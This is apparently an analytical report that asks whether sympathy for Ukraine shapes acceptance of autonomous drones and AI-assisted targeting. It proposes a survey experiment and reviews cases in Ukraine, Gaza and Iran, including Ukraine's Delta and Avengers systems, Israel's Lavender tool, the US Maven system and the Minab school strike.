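The claim requires that people approve of what a friendly country does, and that its conduct change what they think other countries, including their own, may do. *Norms, national identity, and public support for prosecuting soldiers* (2026), an experiment on a different subject, suggests that this second effect is possible. It tested four kinds of information that might make people in the United States and Britain more willing to prosecute their own soldiers for killing civilians.

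Appeals to pride in the military and reminders of the government's legal commitments did little to increase people's willingness to prosecute. The only information that increased it in both countries was that a close, like-minded ally had behaved in a principled way, and the effect depended heavily on which ally the text named. Reports of Russian soldiers abusing Ukrainians also made Americans more willing to prosecute, at least temporarily. People may have wanted their country to live up to an ally's example and to avoid resembling a rival.

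Here the ally's example made people stricter, but it is uncertain whether an ally's example can also make them more permissive. Someone who hears that an ally prosecutes its soldiers may feel ashamed that their own country doesn't, and there is no obvious equivalent when an ally starts using autonomous drones. But permission may be easier to accept than a duty, since it doesn't require anyone to do anything. It also matters which ally sets the example, so results for France or Britain may not apply to Ukraine.

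### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied which country first used an autonomous weapon. Researchers have varied the weapon's error rate, its military advantage and its target. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes a new experiment that varies how words or pictures present the target of an American drone strike and whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It would help show how much machine control affects public support, but it doesn't compare the United States with other users.

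An experiment to fill the gap would need both an earlier user and a later one. Participants would read a short report about an army that had used drones to kill soldiers without a person approving each attack. The report would be randomly varied to name either Ukraine or Russia and to describe the drones as either succeeding or failing. These participants would then all read the same proposal for their own armed forces to buy such drones. Another group would read only the proposal, to show what people thought without a precedent.

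The main question would be whether the participants' country should buy the drones. Researchers should also ask whether it should support a treaty requiring human approval, and whether a country the participants distrust may use the same weapon. The last question would help distinguish a norm from favoritism, because someone who thinks only friendly countries may use autonomous weapons has not accepted a new rule for states in general.

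| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Sympathetic first use | Ukraine's success increases support for buying the drones more than Russia's success does |
| People accept what works | Success increases support by the same amount for either user |
| Fear of falling behind an enemy | Russia's success increases support at least as much as Ukraine's |

Russia invaded Ukraine, so the two countries differ in more than popularity. Some versions of the survey should describe an unnamed country that is either defending itself or attacking a neighbor. If the unnamed defender affected people's answers as much as Ukraine did, people would be responding to self-defense rather than to Ukraine's popularity. Other versions should replace the autonomous drones with piloted ones, to test whether any good news about Ukraine's drones makes people want more drones of every kind.

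Such an experiment would have to be large. The important result is how much success adds to support when Ukraine is the user, minus how much it adds when Russia is. If support is near 50 percent and *n* people read each version, the standard error of that result is about 1/√*n*. With about 230 readers per version, as in Schwartz's last experiment, chance alone could easily produce a result of 10 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect, researchers would need about 800 people per version if the effect is 10 points and about 3,100 if it is 5.

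The choice of countries to survey matters as much as the sample size. Americans and Germans are convenient to survey, but their governments already have strong views on Ukraine. Surveys in India and Brazil would be more informative, because sympathy for Ukraine varies more there and the answers could show whether it affects approval of a weapon.

### Whether governments follow public opinion

Public approval matters to the claim only if it affects what governments do, and some evidence suggests that it does. Schwartz cites an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when they learned that the public supported it. Allison and colleagues cite research finding that polling data changed senior politicians' views on international issues, and that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. In an Oxford doctoral thesis,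 Singer (2024) argues that public opinion has shaped national security policy on new technology, including the American decision to land on the moon.

Officials may also think much like the public. Schwartz points to a review of 162 pairs of experiments run on the public and political elites. In more than 98 percent of the pairs, the two groups moved in the same direction. That makes it more likely that diplomats and defense officials share the public's leniency toward allies, though only an experiment on officials could confirm it.

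Most of this research is about a government's own decision to use force. Criticizing a friendly country's weapons or changing position on a treaty attracts far less attention from voters. For example, most people in the Ipsos polls opposed autonomous weapons, and campaigners for a ban cite polls as evidence of the "dictates of public conscience," a phrase from the Martens clause in the laws of war. Years after the Ipsos polls, governments still hadn't agreed on a binding rule.

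Leaders' expectations of public opinion abroad may matter more than the opinion itself. In the 1950s, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies." Schwartz's results suggest that the public in allied countries may be more forgiving than leaders like Dulles assumed. If Ukraine's government plays down its autonomous drones partly because it fears losing Western support, evidence of a mild public reaction could make it more open about them.

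Governments also influence public opinion. Horowitz argued that people with little information take their views on autonomous weapons from how governments and campaigners discuss them. According to Allison and colleagues, more Democrats eventually supported than opposed President Biden's decision to send Ukraine cluster munitions, while most Republicans opposed it, which suggests that many people were following their party. If a government says nothing about an ally's autonomous weapons, voters may take its silence as a sign that there is nothing to object to. Their approval would then be a result of the government's position rather than a reason for it.

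## Drones in Ukraine and the move toward machine-selected targets

Russia and Ukraine entered the full-scale war in 2022 with drones that people flew by remote control. By 2026 both were testing drones that choose their own targets. Both sides automated the pilot's decisions one at a time, usually because of practical problems such as jamming or a shortage of soldiers.

### The TB2's change of reputation

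The Bayraktar TB2 is a Turkish drone about the size of a small plane that carries guided bombs. A crew on the ground flies it, chooses the target and fires, so the early disputes about it were not about autonomy. Turkey sent TB2s to Libya in 2019 and 2020 despite a UN arms embargo. Azerbaijan used them against Armenian forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Canada then canceled export permits for the drones' Canadian-made cameras.

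Ukraine first used a TB2 drone in combat in October 2021, against Russian-backed forces in the Donbas. Germany and France expressed concern, because a ceasefire there restricted the use of drones. Seven months later, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Lithuanians donated more than 5 million euros within days to buy Ukraine a TB2, and the manufacturer gave them the drone for free.

Ukraine used the TB2 both times, so the invasion must account for most of the change. It increased sympathy for Ukraine, but it also ended the ceasefire that the Germans and French had wanted to protect. Other militaries' use of the TB2 could still draw criticism. In January 2024, Human Rights Watch accused Burkina Faso's military of killing civilians with TB2 strikes. Sales within NATO also did not depend on sympathy for Ukraine after the invasion, since Poland had ordered 24 TB2s in May 2021.

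### Cheap piloted drones and terminal guidance

Large, slow drones became easy targets once Russia organized its air defenses, and both armies turned to small exploding drones. A pilot wearing goggles sees through the drone's camera and steers the drone into its target. The two sides launch thousands of drones a day, and pilots still flew most of them in June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister for the first half of that year, said the drones caused about 95 percent of Russian front-line losses, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*.

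The pilot of such a drone picks the target and can turn the drone away until the last second if the radio link holds, but jamming often breaks the link. One solution is to trail a fiber-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in full control but has drawbacks. The other is terminal guidance, in which software tracks the object the pilot has marked in the video and steers the drone toward it.

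Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews in the spring of 2026, describes the limits of drones that lock on to a target and pursue it. Locking on becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels wide, so good cameras matter as much as good software. Thermal cameras are expensive, which is a problem for single-use drones. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, said Russian operators still had to identify the target before the drone could pursue it.

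When a drone is on terminal guidance and jamming has cut its link, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view or a soldier tries to surrender. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, which may be why terminal guidance seems less objectionable than the steps after it.

The next step can be technically small. Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March that they were using Bumblebee drones made by Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, the drone's software helps it recognize, lock onto and hit a particular target, and the drone can work with or without a pilot.

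### Interceptors that hunt other drones

Interceptors are small, cheap drones that destroy incoming drones, including the long-range Shaheds that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. According to UNITED24 Media, their success rate with AI assistance is as high as 95 percent, and they account for nearly 30 percent of the targets Ukraine shoots down. An interceptor and its target approach each other so fast that even a slight delay can cause a miss, so there is a strong case for letting software steer.

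People are supposed to confirm the target, but their role is shrinking. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* mentions other Ukrainian interceptors that have begun shooting down Shahed drones autonomously.

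The usual objection to autonomous weapons is that a computer shouldn't decide to kill a person. This hardly applies to interceptor drones, which destroy other drones. Interceptors could still make weapons that kill people easier to accept, because engineers can reuse the software that finds and follows moving objects, and soldiers who have seen it work against Shaheds may trust it in those weapons too.

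### The test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

The reported test that opened this discussion went much further. Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the drone company Aero Center, said Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. He said the drones had instructions to fly three to five kilometers, which took about ten minutes, and then switch to "Terminator mode," in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. He described the test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the magazine published his account in June 2026.

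People chose the area and the time. After that, Kokhanovskyy said, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video." Operators later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck," according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only public evidence of the deaths, as UNITED24 Media pointed out two months later. Nobody saw the drones strike, and the area was on an active front where other weapons were also killing people. Neither Tom's Hardware nor dev.ua reports that Kokhanovskyy was present. He also sells drones and wants looser rules for them. The retellings already differ, with Small Wars Journal reporting two dead soldiers and dev.ua reporting several.

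Better evidence may never appear. Gerald Mako warned in Small Wars Journal that drones without a data link may leave behind no video feed or operator's log. An army could then more easily deny an unlawful attack. Investigators can sometimes recover data from a drone that fails to explode, but the side that launched it rarely has a reason to share what it finds.

It is also unclear whether the test succeeded. Ten drones hit two or three soldiers and a truck, which could be a good or bad result depending on what else was in the area. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have shown Ukraine's forces that keeping people involved was more effective. But Kokhanovskyy told the magazine that the project stopped because existing restrictions had kept it from advancing.

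### Ukraine's rule on human verification

If he is right, Ukraine's rule has had a real effect, but descriptions of the rule vary. UNITED24 Media reports that the defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Mako describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage. Taken literally, that would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use openly, so the rule probably concerns who confirms the target, not who steers.

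dev.ua describes a narrower ban that covers only attacks on enemy personnel. It also mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked targets without human help. Those were vehicles, so the attacks would not have broken a rule of that kind, even if there were people inside. None of the three accounts says when the rule took effect, so the 2024 test may not have violated it.

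Ukraine's military doctrine already allowed for autonomy in January 2024, when a document defined unmanned systems as able to perform tasks "autonomously, remotely, or in accordance with a pre-set plan of actions." *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet by Geneva Call, a humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, quotes this definition. The document came about half a year before the reported test and more than two years before the public heard of the test. This order fits Bode and Huelss's theory that military routine changes first and public debate follows.

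Part of the reason for the rule is practical. Software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, according to an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Nobody died, but because of the mistake, those involved decided to leave the final decision to a person, "more from a safety standpoint rather than an ethical one." A rule justified by the software's unreliability loses its justification as the software improves, which would not happen to a rule based on the belief that machines should never choose to kill people.

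Tom's Hardware reported that others at the embassy event said the Ukrainian government was already talking with defense companies about relaxing the rules. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told Reuters that same month that AI could eventually become faster than people, and that human involvement would then slow decisions down.

Ukrainian statements about autonomous weapons are hard to reconcile. In July, Euromaidan Press reported Tsvok's assurance that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human makes the final decision. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that at the end of that month Fedorov, by then out of office, told The New York Times that Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Both statements could be true if a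 person approves each target the software selects. Over Crimea, that would require a working radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

Some critics doubt that the rule means much even when soldiers follow it. In an interview with UNITED24 Media, Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, called the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. The Cipher Brief similarly warns that human review can become nominal when there are more targets than any operator can check. Both criticisms apply at least as much to target-recommendation software, which can propose targets faster than a drone can reach them.

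### Three reported attacks

The 2024 test is one of three well-known cases in which a drone reportedly chose its own target. The first was in Libya in 2020. UN investigators reported in March 2021 that forces allied with Libya's recognized government had hunted down retreating fighters with drones and weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The investigators did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the drone could not attack unless an operator chose the target.

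The third case is the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to a gas station, and that its software was then supposed to find a target there, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, The Insider reported.

| Case | What people chose | What software reportedly chose | Reported victims | Evidence |
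|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Retreating fighters or vehicles | No confirmed deaths | UN report, denied by the manufacturer |
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | An area and a time | Anything it recognized as a target there | A few Russian soldiers | One drone maker's account |
| Russian drone, 2026 | A gas station | An object at the station | Three civilians | Wreckage and code examined by Ukrainian investigators |

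The Russian case has the best evidence, though it comes mainly from Ukraine. According to Meduza's summary of the findings, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, along with terrain images for navigation and code indicating what the software had been trained to attack. Reporters for The New York Times photographed two of the computers, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Neither computer came from the drone that killed the civilians, and that drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article.

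Journalists reacted to the Ukrainian and Russian cases in much the same language. Tom's Hardware called the Ukrainian test a possible "Rubicon moment," and Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* called it a "grim milestone" and treated the deaths as confirmed. An academic told New Scientist that the news was horrendous and a theft of human dignity. After the Russian attack, Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) said Russia had "crossed this threshold." Two days after the attack became public, The Intercept ran Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), which called for action on AI-guided drones in general, not only Russia's.

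Press coverage therefore shows little sign of being more lenient toward Ukraine. But reporters have their own reasons to emphasize a first, so headlines are weaker evidence than what governments say at the UN. New Scientist, for example, reported a possible first autonomous attack on people in 2021, after the Libya report, and another first in 2026, after Kokhanovskyy's interview.

The civilian deaths and the stronger evidence would be enough to explain a harsher reaction to the Russian attack. But the machine seems to have had less autonomy in that attack than in the Ukrainian test. Russian operators picked the gas station, whereas Kokhanovskyy said of his drones, "Everything it sees will be killed." If people were judging only autonomy, they should have found the Ukrainian test more disturbing.

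The Libyan case shows that weak evidence and other disputes can draw attention away from autonomy. The UN investigators' formal complaint about the Kargu-2 was that its delivery broke the arms embargo, which would also have been true of a piloted drone. Turkey was not especially popular in this role, yet no government was punished for letting a machine choose whom to attack. Because there was silence even about an unpopular user, the silence about Ukraine is harder to attribute to sympathy.

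Foreign treatment of the two armies differs more clearly in supply. Much of the reporting on the Russian drone was about how an American computer module had reached it. Nvidia said it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Ukrainian authorities say about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Western governments try to stop those parts from reaching Russia, while Western companies openly supply Ukraine with AI-equipped drones. This unequal treatment began with the invasion and covers weapons of every kind, so it is weak evidence of foreign attitudes toward autonomy.

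### The argument from survival

Ukrainian supporters of autonomous weapons argue that their country needs them because it is fighting for its existence with too few soldiers. Fedorov, the best-known of these supporters, said of letting robots and drones do the fighting, "That is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers." Drone pilots are also in danger, because a special Russian unit, Rubicon, hunts them. Fedorov cited this threat when he told RBC-Ukraine in 2025 that he wanted to move operators away from the front.

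Autonomy could also let a small army do more with the soldiers it has. A Ukrainian drone developer known as Walrus told Euromaidan Press that one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once. Glavnoe.in.ua's *Budanov announces transition to a new phase of war* (2026) reports that Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, argued in April 2026 that both armies had reached the limit of existing ways of controlling drones.

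The danger to drone pilots is a better argument for remote control than for machine-selected targets. Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that an operator should be able to fly a battlefield drone from any city in the country. That would protect pilots from Rubicon while they still chose the targets. Only jamming and the shortage of pilots require more than remote control, and fiber-optic cables already help with jamming.

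Other Ukrainians question whether the technology is ready. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that pilots could spot, even after training on battlefield footage. Snow can confuse software trained mostly on summer images. After Ukraine's Spiderweb operation against Russian air bases, the Russians put new paint and tires on their planes, which could make it harder for software to recognize them. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) reports that some commanders consider talk of a rapid shift to robots out of touch with trench warfare. A drone that mistakes its own side for the enemy also threatens the survival of an army short of soldiers.

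Under the laws of war, even a country defending itself must distinguish civilians from soldiers and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Mako argues that these judgments require a person, and that responsibility becomes hard to trace when software makes the choice. Hoskins doesn't dispute the law but doubts it will restrain a desperate country, which in his words "will use whatever means possible."

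His prediction may be accurate, but predicting what a country will do doesn't justify it. Russia's leaders also describe their war as a fight for survival. Other states would have to decide whose claim to believe, and sympathy for Ukraine could matter most in that decision. They could make an exception for a country under invasion without accepting autonomous weapons in general.

Fedorov has gone beyond asking for an exception and has made an argument for every country to arm, including countries at peace. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," he told Kramer, and countries that have them "will be protected." Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026) similarly warns that democracies that don't invest in such technology may lose the ability to defend themselves.

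The nuclear comparison is weak, however. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and only nine states have them. The computer in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars, and anyone can buy one from a reseller. A country's enemies would soon have a weapon that cheap too, so owning it would offer much less protection.

### Adoption abroad

Foreign governments have quickly adopted Ukrainian drone methods, and they mostly cite results as the reason. In June 2025 Britain's defense secretary, John Healey, presented a review of the armed forces to Parliament and said drones were killing more people in Ukraine than artillery was. A month later the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to buy small drones faster and noted that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. Both arguments relied on how deadly the drones were rather than on Ukraine being in the right,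 so equally deadly Russian drones would have supported the same conclusion.

Governments also cite the threat they face. Poland and Romania turned to Merops, an American interceptor system, in response to Russian drones entering their airspace in September 2025. Ukrainian soldiers also use Merops, and its combat record probably contributed to the two governments' decisions.

Ukraine's own weapons have been harder to buy. The government approved its first clear procedure for exporting them on 1 July 2026 and limited it to partner countries (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine approves mechanism for partner countries to procure Ukrainian weapons*). Joint production started earlier, with Britain agreeing in 2025 to mass-produce a Ukrainian-designed interceptor drone. Britain planned to send the drones to Ukraine, so the project is better evidence of support for Ukraine than of a change in how British forces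 fight.

The restriction to partners, like the similar limit on who may train software on Ukrainian combat footage, is another reason friendly countries could adopt the technology first even if sympathy played no part.

Goodwill toward Ukraine still matters indirectly, because it helps Western companies develop autonomous weapons faster, even if it persuades no government that such weapons are right. Tsvok told Reuters that Ukraine is where companies "can understand whether your system works." An American or German company can test its software there and advertise the fact, whereas one that did the same with Russia would face sanctions and disgrace.

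Forces without Ukraine's international support have also learned from the war. Kurdish guerrillas are drawing on Ukrainian drone lessons, according to Small Wars Journal. Russia has arrived at much the same technology as Ukraine. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could be operating on a battlefield within a few years. Drones have spread well beyond the countries that sympathize with Ukraine, which is consistent with armies copying whatever works.

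Other armies have so far adopted mostly the less disputed part of Ukraine's experience, cheap piloted drones and interceptors. Changes in doctrine would be better evidence that Ukraine's example has made machine-selected targets acceptable, but there is little sign of them. The United States revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, a year into the war, and kept the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. Mako, writing after the Ukrainian test became public, wanted the US government to specify when commanders may take people out of the loop. He worried that American forces would otherwise settle the question themselves during a war.

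The change may also be more visible in targeting software than in the drones themselves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, an army could have a human pilot for every drone and still leave much of the targeting decision to a machine.

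## AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Ukraine, Israel and the United States have all used software to find and rank targets in recent wars, leaving the formal approval of attacks to people. The three countries had very different standing abroad, but Ukraine, which was widely supported, was not the first to use such software. In 2017 the US military began Project Maven, a program to search drone footage for possible targets, and in 2021 Israel used a tool for rating suspected militants in Gaza. If Ukraine's example made such software more acceptable, it did so by improving the reputation of an existing practice.

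### From sensor to strike

The American software company Palantir developed Project Maven into the Maven Smart System. Pentagon officials have described the system in some detail, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains how it works. It collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield. Officers can have it list possible targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. For each target, it suggests which unit should attack, from what direction and with what munition. An officer then orders the strike by clicking on a screen. Afterward the system reviews damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

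By the time the officer gives approval, the software has already influenced which objects appear on the list, their order and what information the officer sees about them.

The number of targets also affects how carefully an army can check them. Suppose a thorough check takes 30 minutes. Checking 1,000 targets, about as many as American forces struck in Iran in the first 24 hours, would take 500 hours. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could finish in under six hours. An army that wants more strikes must either assign more reviewers or shorten the review, and a shorter review requires less staff time. However, a fast pace of strikes doesn't prove that the review was hasty, because armies prepare many targets before a war begins.

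Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites studies in which people kept relying on automated recommendations even when other information contradicted them.

People made similar mistakes before they had such software. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged." He thought AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing military tasks. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterward, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

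### Delta and Avengers in Ukraine

Delta is the Ukrainian military's digital command network. According to Digital State's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, soldiers use it on phones, tablets and laptops to see friendly and enemy positions on a live map, share intelligence and plan drone missions. Janes reported that Denys Shmyhal, then the defense minister, ordered its use at every level of the armed forces and said troops used it to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day.

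Avengers is the AI platform within Delta that searches for targets. According to *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, it analyzes video from drones and fixed cameras and marks about 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of military equipment a week. UNITED24 Media reported that Shmyhal said Avengers identified 70 percent of unique pieces of enemy equipment, in an average of 2.2 seconds.

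The 70 percent figure is the share of enemy equipment the software finds, not the share of the vehicles it marks that are the enemy's. Suppose drone video shows 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 belong to the enemy, and the software marks 70 of those. If it also marks 5 percent of the other 900, that adds 45 errors, and about 39 percent of the vehicles it marks are not the enemy's. With an error rate of 1 percent, that share falls to about 11 percent. Ukraine's published figures don't include this error rate, so they can't be used to work out how much depends on the person checking the software's results.

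Such errors are part of why Ukrainian forces kept people in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said in March 2025 that no regulation required them to (Nover, 2025). This suggests that the defense ministry's reported ban on fully autonomous operation either came later or was informal.

Palantir's contribution is harder to measure. The Conversation reports that Maven has also been used in Ukraine, but the figures for Delta and Avengers don't show how many targets Maven supplied.

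### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as targets. Human Rights Watch explained how such a system probably works. Developers start with data about people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group. An algorithm looks for characteristics these people share, then searches for them in everyone else and gives each person a score. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a target, so lowering it produces more targets without new intelligence.

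The characteristics can be weak evidence. An Israeli intelligence chief's 2021 book on a similar "target machine" suggested that being in a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, could raise a person's score. Civilians fleeing a war also change phones and addresses.

Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. The Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, and its military said AI had helped select many of them, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military claimed that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, but critics doubted this.

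The most serious allegations concerned human approval. A source told +972 that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, according to an excerpt in Longreads (2024). Ynetnews reported that, according to sources, an intelligence unit had checked a random sample and found Lavender 90 percent accurate. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources' accounts, reported that the system had listed as many as 37,000 people. At 90 percent accuracy, about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake.

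The Israeli army denied much of this. It told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that the army did not use AI to identify or predict who was a militant. It said analysts had to check each target independently and commanders weighed the expected civilian harm of each strike.

Part of the disagreement is about rules versus practice. The army's directives could have required an independent check that officers under pressure performed in 20 seconds. The army's denial that software predicted who was a militant is harder to accept. In February 2023, before the war, the head of AI at an Israeli intelligence unit gave a talk on a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists." Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

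Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the Israeli army used the tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argued that nobody could fully check the reports without access to the systems. It still concluded that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

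*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from recommending a building to displaying it on a map, so Maven may not have chosen all the targets. The Pentagon had combined Maven with Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, in late 2024. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed the use of advanced AI tools but did not name them, DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

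On the first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor put the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other counts exceeded 170. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building had been converted to civilian use.

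AI's role in the attack is disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. O'Connor later cited media reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. All of these could have contributed, because software that uses an outdated record can repeat the record's errors, and a rushed reviewer may miss them. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

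A competing explanation has little to do with AI. In 2025 the Trump administration ended a program to reduce civilian harm that called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one. These cuts could have made a mistake like Minab more likely even if officers had compiled the target list by hand.

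After the attack, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If this is correct, the command treated AI as part of the solution, which suggests that AI had become an ordinary part of American targeting.

### How others reacted

Ukraine advertised its targeting software, and foreign partners wanted to work with it. Janes reported that Britain had agreed with Ukraine to use Ukrainian data and expertise in AI projects. The first two projects involved turning fiber-optic cables into sensors and developing low-power chips for unmanned systems, so neither showed that Britain had accepted Ukraine's way of selecting targets. Ukraine's software appears to have drawn little legal criticism, although a Ukrainian guardsman told AI Frontiers that he had seen AI guidance lock onto targets whether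 or not they were civilian vehicles.

Lavender drew much more criticism from journalists, lawyers and human rights groups. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that one critic called it a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine." Human Rights Watch argued that the system reversed a basic rule of war, that people are presumed to be civilians, by treating them as targets based on a score.

The strongest official reactions followed the Minab attack. L'Orient Today's *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026) reports that the UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate in March at Iran's request, where some states expressed outrage and the UN rights chief urged the United States to finish its investigation. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organization of judges and lawyers, called for an investigation of the attack as a potential war crime.

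In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Iran. The mission found that American forces had acted recklessly by failing to verify the target (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies carrying out that strike. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that the mission also accused Iran of crimes against humanity for its crackdown on protesters. The legal scholar Gabor Rona thought the mission could have made a more convincing case against the United States (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

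These official criticisms were mainly about the deaths and the failure to check the target, and they would have applied equally if officers had not used AI. Iran did object to AI itself when its UN ambassador condemned "the weaponization of AI" at the Security Council in November, but a country under attack has reason to object to whatever its enemy uses.

| Case | What the software looked for | Setting | Civilian harm | Main reaction |
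|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Military vehicles and equipment | Largely a front line | Little publicly linked to the software | Official publicity and foreign cooperation |
| Israel in Gaza | People and buildings | Crowded cities | Heavy, but the software's share is unknown | Criticism from journalists, lawyers and rights groups |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | Military and industrial sites, commanders | A whole country | More than 150 dead in Minab, with AI's role disputed | UN debate and war crimes findings |

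Ukraine, the most widely supported user of AI-assisted targeting, received the mildest reaction, as we would expect if sympathy for the first user makes the technology more acceptable. But its software was also used to find equipment rather than people, mostly in places where fewer civilians lived. Those differences could explain the milder reaction even if nobody had cared who was using the software.

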